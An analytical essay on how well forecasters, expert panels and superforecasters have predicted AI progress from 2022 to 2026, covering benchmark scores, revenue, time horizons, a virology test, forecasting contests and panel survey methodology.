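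Hypermind's second round closed on 14 August, a month after Steinhardt had published his forecasts and reasoning. On MATH, Hypermind's forecast was better than his, with a narrower distribution that still contained the result. On MMLU, the result was again far outside the crowd's distribution. Steinhardt had criticised that forecast in advance. Hypermind's median was 72.5% when he wrote, and he calculated that just combining two published advances, Minerva and DeepMind's Chinchilla model, would give 74.2%.

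Hypermind's second miss on MMLU comes closer to showing underreaction than anything in the first year. The crowd had just seen a result well above its forecast, and its next forecast for the same benchmark was again far too low. Other explanations are possible, though. One reader asked whether the crowd's figure included forecasts from 2021 that nobody had updated, which would make inattention the cause. A participant thought that Hypermind's traders were less informed than forecasters elsewhere, and suspected that the site had lowered uninformed forecasters' predictions by displaying the current score next to the question.

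Steinhardt checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. For MATH, he had combined overall trends with a list of specific improvements, such as larger models and better ways of getting a model to reason step by step. He had expected only some of these improvements to happen and to add perhaps 14 points in total, but most of them happened. The list also omitted an important improvement, the additional data that larger models usually train on. Adding 14 points to 50.3% gives about 64%, which was too low, so the trends must have raised his median. A list of foreseeable improvements tends to fall short because it omits those the forecaster hasn't thought of.

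The contest's rules helped him too. The paper that set the MATH record also described a method of choosing among a model's answers that raised the score by about ten points, but the method used training data that the question excluded. With those ten points, the result would probably have been above his median.

Two results are too few to establish that anyone had learned to forecast well. One landed below Steinhardt's median and one above. If the questions are independent, a well-calibrated forecaster has a 50% chance of such a split, and a forecaster so biased that 80% of results land above their medians has a 32% chance. The split is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely under good calibration as under that bias, and it is even less informative because both records came from the same model, GPT-4. The results do rule out, at least for these two questions, an error on the scale of the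 crowd's in 2021.

Steinhardt's later forecasts also have no proper baseline, because in 2021 he had published only an impression, without a distribution. Hypermind is the only forecaster in his comparison with scored forecasts from both years, and it missed MMLU badly both times. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from the record that machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. The data are too thin to support that conclusion, since the evidence about researchers in the first year came from conversations, and the resolved evidence in the second year came from one professor and two questions.

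Steinhardt was more cautious, suggesting that researchers who bother to register a forecast are more likely to be right, and that people take more care over a written number than a casual remark. If so, the apparent improvement is partly due to a change in who was forecasting and how hard they tried.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT was larger, and its participants had to discuss their forecasts. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 people, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts on the risks under discussion, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first submitted forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group,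 and everyone forecast again after a second round of debate. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

Minerva appeared during the first stage and affected the groups differently. The superforecasters' initial 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, barely above what Minerva had already achieved. Steinhardt attributes this to their failure to predict Minerva, and adds that some experts may have heard about the paper in time. By the final stage, the superforecasters had raised their forecasts considerably. One participant cited the Hypermind result as a warning not to underestimate future progress, so the first contest's failure influenced at least one forecast in the second.

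The tournament asked about 2024 and 2030, so in August 2023 Steinhardt could only estimate how accurate its forecasts would be. In *AI forecasting two years in* he used the Metaculus crowd's forecast, which had an extra year of information, as a stand-in for the outcome. By that forecast, the chance that the score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile was about 25% on MATH and 50% on MMLU, when it should have been 5%. For the AI experts it was about 15% and 30%. Both groups had given too little probability to high scores, even though the experts' median for MATH, 80%, was almost the same as Steinhardt's 80.7%.

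By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI outcomes. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages. The last row covers the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
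|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The institute's post doesn't define "the achieved outcome" for the three benchmarks. The probability of any exact score is close to zero, so these figures must refer to a range of scores or to a threshold. If the outcome was a narrow range, even an excellent forecaster would have given it a low probability, so 9.3% wouldn't indicate a poor forecast. If it was "this score or higher", 9.3% means that the result fell near the superforecasters' 91st percentile. The comparison between the groups is more reliable, because the same definition presumably applied to both.

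The Olympiad result is easier to interpret because it is a single event. The superforecasters gave it about a 1-in-43 chance and the experts about 1 in 12. Both groups had enough warning to reconsider, though events that unlikely do happen. When Steinhardt published the first Hypermind results in July 2022, a reader noticed that the Metaculus forecast for an AI gold medal had hardly moved after Minerva's large gain on competition problems, and wondered whether too few people were updating that question. A forecaster who treats school competition problems and Olympiad problems as related should have moved both forecasts.

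### Where the same forecasters expected too much

Superforecasters and experts instead overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

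In both AI and climate, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. A general tendency to underestimate technology can't explain both results. People who work on a technology may expect more from it, which can make their forecasts look insightful when progress is fast. However, the AI and climate experts were largely different people, and two climate questions are too few to establish such a habit.

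Across all the resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between groups of participants. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations and wasn't statistically significant. The four AI outcomes give some support for trusting the experts' forecasts of AI, but the tournament as a whole doesn't support a general preference for either group.

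Another reason for care is that few experts answered some questions. Only five domain experts in the tournament forecast when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. If similarly few answered the benchmark questions, replacing one or two of them could have noticeably changed the experts' figures.

The experts and superforecasters also forecast spending on training. Both groups expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million, according to Planned Obsolescence, whose author expected a run costing more than $1 billion by 2025. Spending soon passed the tournament's forecast for 2024. Readers of the full results found that the experts had started much higher than the superforecasters but lowered their forecasts during the discussions, moving further from the actual outcome, while the superforecasters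 raised theirs a little. Pooling opinions usually helped, since the tournament's median forecasts were considerably more accurate than the average participant's. But pooling helps most when people's errors differ, and discussion can make those errors more alike.

### A virology test that models passed early

The institute later ran a study in which the surprise came much sooner after the forecast. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters invited for their results in geopolitical tournaments. Participants estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, how that risk would change if language models acquired certain abilities, and when the models would acquire them.

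One ability was to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 virologists helped write the test, which has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that experts with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-fields, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the test.

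In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median respondent expected models to match the top team only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested the teams and found that o3 had matched the best of them by April 2025. The paper adds that models had probably reached another of the listed abilities, strong performance on long questions about biological threats.

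According to a heading in the same post, experts are underestimating "current" capabilities, but the post's summary places the achievements in the months after the survey. If a model could already match the virologists at the time of the survey, the respondents were wrong about the present. Otherwise, they made an ordinary forecasting error, though a large one of at least five years. Nobody had yet compared models with teams on this test, so the respondents couldn't have looked up the answer. By the time the institute published the study, however, anyone who still held the median view was wrong about a model that already existed.

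Forecasts about AI in a specialised field are prone to this sort of error because they require knowledge of both the field and current AI. The institute chose its experts for their knowledge of biology and biosecurity. They could judge how hard the laboratory problems were, but many may not have followed what the newest language models could do. The generalist forecasters, who specialised in neither area, did no better on this question. Forecasters who are unsure what current models can do should give a wider distribution of dates, including some probability that the date has already passed.

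The error also affected the estimates of risk. The median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team by early 2026. As an illustration, suppose one person held both views, though the two medians may belong to different people. Her 0.3% would average over the possibilities that AI did and did not reach that level, weighted by how likely she thought each was. Even if she saw no risk without that ability, she could have given AI at most a 0.3/1.5 = 20% chance of having it. On learning that models had it, she should have raised her risk estimate fivefold, unless she also changed her mind about what the test measures.

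She might well have changed her mind about the test. Troubleshooting on paper is one part of laboratory work, and a model that answers such questions may help a beginner less than the score suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports on a randomised trial that tested this directly by giving people access to language models for laboratory tasks. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. The superforecasters had predicted the trial's results more accurately than the biosecurity and virology experts had.

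### Which misses share a cause

Counting each forecast separately would make the record look much worse than it is, because several forecasters failed to anticipate the same paper, Minerva. It overturned the Hypermind crowd's forecast for MATH in 2022, Lifland's forecast of the same score, and the superforecasters' first-stage forecast in the XPT. It also put Samotsvety's forecast for 2026 in doubt. These misses show that the mistake was common among careful forecasters and not limited to one website or group, but one paper is little evidence of how often such surprises happen.

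GPT-4 held both records in 2023, which links the second year's results in the same way. The XPT's results on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are also related, since a better general-purpose language model will usually score higher on all three. Olympiad gold came later and required much harder mathematics, so it should count partly as separate evidence. So should the virology test, which covers a different subject and had different forecasters. Even these two outcomes came within three months of each other in 2025, and both depended on language models getting better at hard technical problems.

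Low expectations of spending may have caused several of the misses. Someone who thought that the largest training run of 2030 would cost less than $200 million would also expect smaller models for the rest of the decade, and so lower scores on almost every test of language models. This explains less of the 2022 surprise on MATH, because Minerva had extra training on about 26 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mathematical text. A forecaster could have predicted the model's size correctly and still underestimated the effect of that training.

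The crowd's errors were either small or in the opposite direction on the vision benchmarks and the climate questions, which had little to do with language models. This fits better with the main mistake being about language models than with careful forecasters being timid about all technological change.

The strength of the XPT's evidence for the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' also depends on how much the misses overlap. If the four AI outcomes were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' probabilities as on the superforecasters', which is the product of the ratios in the last column of the table. If they were really one event counted four times, the evidence would be about as strong as a single row, a factor of between two and four. Because the outcomes all depended on language models, the right odds for a reader who began with no preference between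 the groups are much nearer to 3 to 1 than to 65 to 1 in the experts' favour.

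## Short-range forecasts for 2025 and 2026, with errors in both directions

By the end of 2024, people who followed AI forecasting knew that careful forecasters had greatly underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark. Several groups then published forecasts with deadlines only a year or two away, which can be checked against results. Most of them still underestimated benchmark scores and company revenue, though usually by much less than in 2022. Some of the best-known forecasts overestimated how useful AI would be at work.

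### A survey of people who expected fast progress

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest collected predictions for the end of 2025. Its *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that 421 people took part, after the site advertised the survey on Twitter and through its mailing list and networks.

The respondents were volunteers with a strong interest in AI. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, reports that 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in the field, mostly five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The survey therefore tests how well people who already expected fast progress could predict it a year ahead.

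The Cybench benchmark consists of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, and the OSWorld benchmark consists of simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. The last column of the table divides the median respondent's forecast gain by the actual gain. A figure of 1 means the forecast was exactly right, and a lower figure means it was too low.

| Question | Starting level | Median forecast | Result | Forecast gain ÷ actual gain |
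|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.27 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | About 7 |

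Four of the five benchmark results were above the median, but two were so close that they hardly count as errors. By the same calculation, the Hypermind crowd's forecast for MATH in June 2022 comes to about 0.13, much lower than any of these forecasts.

More than a third of the respondents also gave 80% intervals. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of those intervals contained the result, almost exactly as good calibration requires. For revenue, only 58% did. The benchmark average is weaker evidence of calibration than the number of forecasters suggests, because more than a hundred people were forecasting the same five results, and those results tend to rise and fall together.

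Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 predicted benchmark scores slightly more accurately than those who expected such machines by 2030, but chance could easily explain the difference. Someone can expect high benchmark scores and still think they are weak evidence of when AI will replace workers.

### Starting points that were wrong

While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it scored about 24% on FrontierMath, where the record had been 2%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast made before the announcement was about 30 points below the final result, and the median forecast made afterward was about 10 points above it. The overall median of 40% was close to the result only because it combined forecasts that were far too low with forecasts that were somewhat too high.

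The forecasts of about 11% and about 51% came from different groups. If the same people had made both, they would have revised by 40 points when the result justified 30. That would be overreaction, the opposite of the usual complaint about AI forecasters. Part of the ten-point overshoot came from the way the score was measured. The 24% was OpenAI's own figure, while the final result came from Epoch AI's tests, in which o3 reached 18.7% at best. That difference could account for about half of the overshoot.

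Out-of-date figures also contributed to the two largest underestimates. AI Digest told respondents that the Cybench record was 35%, because its staff did not know that the US AI Safety Institute had measured OpenAI's o1 model at 45%. The actual result was 20 points above the median forecast, so the missing ten points could explain up to half of the error. Respondents' comments suggest other causes. Some called the tasks hard without looking at how fast scores were rising, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

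For revenue, the survey used OpenAI's figure from August 2024. By the end of that year, the companies' combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple each year, but even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Most of the error therefore came from unexpectedly fast growth, with a small part due to the old figure.

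Respondents overestimated scores on only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. They argued that its coding tasks suited the new reasoning models, that companies worked hard to raise their scores on it, and that scores climb quickly in the middle of a benchmark's range. These arguments were sensible, but flaws in the benchmark may have limited the scores. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. At least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems were therefore faulty, and a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. Epoch AI had earlier doubted this explanation, partly because the models it had tested had collectively solved 87% of the problems. But OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which may help them pass faulty tests.

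The survey also covered OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models could be. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for hacking, 65% for autonomous action and 30% for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. Epoch AI concluded that all three happened. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. The weapons question accounts for most of the error, and without it the average is 0.14. Resolving that question took some judgement, because OpenAI had replaced its rating system in April 2025 and AI Digest had then expected to leave the question unresolved.

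### What a broader panel expected

The AI Digest respondents did fairly well, but they were not the people whose forecasts had been too low in 2022, so their results can't show that anyone had learned from that failure. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a better guide to what experts in general expect. The Forecasting Research Institute has used it to survey AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly since 2025.

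In a forecasting round that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon reached 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

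A reader objected that the test had only 15 problems. A score of 33% is five problems, and the forecast of 14% is about two. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore solved only two problems that none of them had solved.

Luck matters a good deal on a test this small. A model that could solve 14% of such problems in the long run would still get five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. If ten such models took the test and their successes were independent, there would be a 39% chance that at least one got five or more. The result is therefore modest evidence about what AI can do. But the panel had to predict the record, and on a small test the record is likely to be set by a strong model that was also lucky. Forecasters who allowed for that would have given a higher median and a wider range.

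In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon at 80% success for the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). When the round opened on 20 April, the highest value was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the round had closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

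The median expert forecast growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the 255 days to the end of December, or a doubling about every 216 days. This is very close to the 207-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues had measured for the 50% horizon between 2019 and early 2025. The forecast matched the long-run trend, even though the horizon had been rising faster since 2024. In less than three weeks, the record had nearly reached the experts' median for December.

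The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, which implies a sharp slowdown. Growth from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours at the end of 2030 would mean doubling only about every three years. The two medians may come from different people, so perhaps no single expert held both views, but anyone who did would need a reason to expect growth to slow about fivefold just after 2026. The superforecasters' date was 2028, which implies a much milder slowdown.

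### When AI would match the forecasters

LEAP's members also predicted how AI would progress at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems and compares them with superforecasters who answered questions in 2024. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reported that the superforecasters were still ahead of every model in October 2025. A LEAP report the following February gave median dates for AI to beat the superforecasters' score. Superforecasters said 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026).

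In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters. The benchmark has "dataset" questions, which come from regularly updated figures such as share prices, and "market" questions, which come from forecasting platforms. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was slightly ahead of the superforecasters' median on the market questions. On all questions together, a test of whether the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if they were, a difference at least as large would appear by chance 41% of the time.

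A high p-value does not prove that they are equal, because too little data can also produce one. The LEAP question was also about beating superforecasters, which is harder than matching them. In July 2026, the dates of 2028 and 2030 began to look too late, but the announcement did not refute them.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the institute had compared AI systems that improve every month with people who last took part in 2024. Those people had worked mostly alone and hardly updated their answers, although research on superforecasters shows that teams do better. Good Judgment also suspected that some systems were copying market prices. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. In a test by the Financial Times, an AI system forecasting US interest-rate decisions did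 as well as the market, but its explanations showed that it relied heavily on the market's estimates.

Some superforecasters on the panel had raised similar objections before anyone claimed parity. One pointed out that if enough systems take the test, one will eventually pass by chance. People who gave an early date may therefore have been predicting a benchmark result more than AI's forecasting ability.

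Metaculus avoids the problem of the old baseline by having professional forecasters answer new questions alongside bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores of the ten best bots against ten professionals, where zero is a tie and negative numbers mean the professionals won. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026, when the difference was far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the near-tie applies only to the best systems.

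In February 2026 Metaculus projected that AI could outperform its professional forecasters by mid-2027. People who extrapolated trends expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. So far, these projections look better than the panel's medians. An AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One human forecaster wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he writes that they are now close, though he has since started working with a company that builds such systems.

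These contests mostly use short-term questions with clear answers. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash.

### Todd's scoring of October 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), founder of the AI safety-focused organisation 80,000 Hours, compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. In his ranking, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were still too low, and the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. But he suggests that what the leaders expected within six months took six to eighteen months, up to three times as long as they said.

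Much of his sample consists of questions he had answered himself, either informally in an article of March 2025 or formally as a member of LEAP. It is not a random sample of forecasts about AI. He compares some of his answers with those of the panel's other groups, and discusses the scenario *AI 2027* and a survey of AI researchers. The table shows some of the forecasts with their deadlines.

| Question | Deadline | Forecast | Reached |
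|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | End of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | End of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | End of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| 80% time horizon | End of 2026 | Todd: 6 hours | About 3 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | End of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

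Todd published in October 2026, before forecasts for that December could be fully scored. Results in July can show that a December forecast was too low, but nobody can show that it was too high until the year ends. Anyone who scores forecasts before their deadlines will therefore find underestimates first. This also applies to LEAP's questions about programming and time horizons, but not to the AI Digest survey, whose organisers waited for the end of 2025 and found errors in both directions.

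The effect can't explain a forecast of 32% when the result was already 94%, but it weakens the conclusion that almost every forecast was too low, since some of the overestimates may not have reached their target dates. Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may be too high. He also notes that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or GDP by now.

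Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was reasonable, and such a forecast should turn out too low half the time. His second reason is that he misjudged scale, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as a sign that a score of 10% would next rise to about 12%, when the comparable step would have been a rise to 20%. On the logistic curve that METR uses for success rates, a rise from 2% to 4% takes a gain of 0.71 units and a rise from 10% to 20% takes 0.81, but a rise from 10% to 12% takes only 0.20. A forecaster who adds a few points a year to a low score will therefore predict far too little progress once the score begins to climb.

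The largest error Todd describes is in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand published AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the prize problems, which mathematicians may take years to check. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. If the proof holds, he was badly wrong, and the researchers' median date was about 28 years too late.

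### Forecasts that expected too much of AI at work

METR ran a randomised trial of how AI tools from early 2025 affected the work of open-source software developers. Both the developers and outside experts predicted that the tools, which people were already using, would save time. But tasks took longer when developers could use AI, as the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) notes. The biology experts who failed to foresee how soon models would match virologists made the opposite mistake about models from around the same time.

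METR's later work suggests AI has since become more useful to some developers. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* relays METR's finding that Anthropic's internal index of AI capability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think higher spending and other inputs explain much of it. The finding does not overturn the trial, because it concerns a whole company's research and later tools, but it is a reason not to apply the trial's result to 2026.

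The trial also affected the record of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. The AI Futures Project, which wrote it, later graded its predictions for 2025. For each one, the group compared the pace of events with the pace in the scenario. Overall, events had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

That figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly as expected. The group averaged by category so that computing power would not dominate. The simple average of the 15 predictions is 0.75, and the median is 0.84.

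Progress on SWE-bench Verified was much slower than in the scenario. The AI Futures Project had predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. The group had also overestimated how much AI tools were already speeding up AI research, because METR hadn't yet published its trial. In a reply to readers, one of the group's authors said that their estimate of the speed-up for late 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for early 2025. But revenue was slightly higher than predicted, with OpenAI reaching about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

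A mistake in the scenario's published graph makes its time-horizon forecast hard to score, because readers could have relied on either the graph or the group's model. The 80% horizon rose 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph.

The group judged most of its descriptions of 2025 to be on pace, but that judgment is easier to dispute. One reader pointed out that the scenario's main AI system for that period should have had an 80% time horizon of between a week and a month, far longer than any real model's. He asked how predictions about that system could count as mostly correct.

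*AI 2027* described the course of events its authors thought most likely. Their median dates were later, as is usual for timelines with a long tail of late years, so they should have expected real progress to be somewhat slower than in the scenario. By October 2026, Todd put the actual pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's and called *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts.

Naam makes a stronger criticism of forecasts that rely on time horizons. In late 2026 OpenAI and Google published data on how often their own staff's AI systems complete tasks of different lengths. Naam calculates that the longest tasks these systems complete 80% of the time would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he adjusted for unclear instructions and faulty tools. He found that estimates of METR's time horizon based on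 a general index of benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one. The time horizon forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too long.

Part of the difference comes from how METR measures a task's length. It times people who are generally skilled but may be new to the particular code, and an expert in that code might be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for the full factor of ten still leaves a gap of about a factor of three or four. Naam accepts this kind of adjustment but thinks the remaining gap is too large to ignore. The choice of an 80% success rate also matters, because a company that can tolerate more failures would report a much longer horizon.

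A constant gap of a factor of 33 would only delay autonomous AI research by about five doublings, or roughly 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If that continues, METR's time horizon will become a poor guide to when AI can do research on its own. Four months of data from one company, on tasks its staff chose to give to AI, can't settle whether the gap is growing.

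Naam concedes that the benchmark forecasts may be correct about the benchmark itself. A LEAP member who predicted 3.4 hours for METR's measure probably guessed too low, but someone who read that measure as the length of ordinary work AI could do unaided greatly overestimated that length.

### Scores, revenue and practical use

Forecast accuracy has varied with what people tried to forecast, partly because some quantities are easier to forecast than others. Benchmark scores have published histories and a fixed maximum, so a forecaster can usually look up the current best score, extend the trend and check how close it is to the maximum. The remaining errors come from sudden jumps, small tests and faulty questions. AI companies also train models to do well on tests they expect to report, which speeds up progress on those tests more than elsewhere.

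Revenue has no nearby ceiling, and errors in its growth rate multiply. Respondents expected revenue to triple in 2025, but it reached about 1.6 times their forecast, a difference of about $11 billion. Even *AI 2027* later turned out too low. It forecast that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

High revenue is compatible with short internal task horizons because customers pay for AI that works under supervision. A programmer may save time with a tool that often fails if checking its work is quick. Revenue can therefore grow well before AI can reliably complete long tasks on its own. Revenue also depends on prices and on how many people have started using the products, so forecasters who underestimated it may have misjudged customers as much as AI.

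Practical use is the hardest of the three to forecast, because people disagree about how to measure it and often don't know its current level. Developers can be wrong even about whether a tool saves them time. A forecast that starts from a mistaken impression will be wrong even if the extrapolation is correct.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found a similar division in earlier forecasts. Forecasters had underestimated benchmarks but overestimated computing power, counts of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. In the later forecasts, however, most predictions of revenue were well below the results. An error on benchmarks in one year therefore doesn't reliably predict the direction of the next error on economic effects.

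## Expert panels asked the same question again

LEAP, Metaculus and the research group AI Impacts have all repeated long-range questions about AI that nobody can score yet. In each case, the latest respondents expected more from AI than the previous ones did, or expected it sooner. But a group's answer can change without anyone changing their mind, because different people may have answered or the same people may have read the question differently.

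### The same people or a new sample

LEAP surveys the same panel repeatedly. AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, draws a new sample each time from people who recently published at leading conferences. Anyone can join Metaculus or stop updating their forecasts there, so its crowd always includes both old and new forecasters.

A panel measures change more precisely. Suppose n people answer each time, and their answers have variance σ². If the second group is new, chance alone gives the difference between the two averages a variance of 2σ²/n. If the same people answer twice, and r is the correlation between their first and second answers, the variance is

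2σ²(1 − r)/n.

If people's answers in two rounds correlate at 0.8, a panel of 200 measures change as precisely as two separate samples of 1,000 each. Most people who expect more progress than their colleagues one year still do the next, and these lasting differences cancel out when researchers compare each person's two answers. Such differences matter a good deal in AI forecasting. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute's first report on LEAP, attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between people and half to each person's own uncertainty.

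Dropout can skew a panel's results, because members who stay may revise their forecasts differently from those who leave. Members who remember their previous answer may keep close to it, which would look like underreaction. Answering questions about AI every month may also teach members so much that they stop resembling other experts.

### A small average shift and large individual ones

LEAP asked its members in summer 2025 how important AI would be to society in 2040, and asked again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Members answered on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster and writer Nate Silver, which ranks technologies from 1 to 10 by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, for a "technology of the decade". Level 8 is for a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 for one of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 for one of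 the epoch, where the scale places the rise of humans.

Each member divided 100% among the levels. The expected level is the average of the levels, weighted by those probabilities, so someone who gives 50% to level 7, 30% to level 8 and 20% to level 9 has an expected level of 7.7. The Forecasting Research Institute matched the first and second answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, and also reported the change among the public.

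| Group | Average expected level, summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved almost twice as far as the experts and closed about half of the gap between them.

Of the 264 participants, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% (about 40 people) rose by more than a level and 11% (about 29) fell by more than a level. Such moves can cancel out in an average. For example, if three people in a group of ten go up two levels, two go down two levels and five don't move, the average rises by only 0.2 levels.

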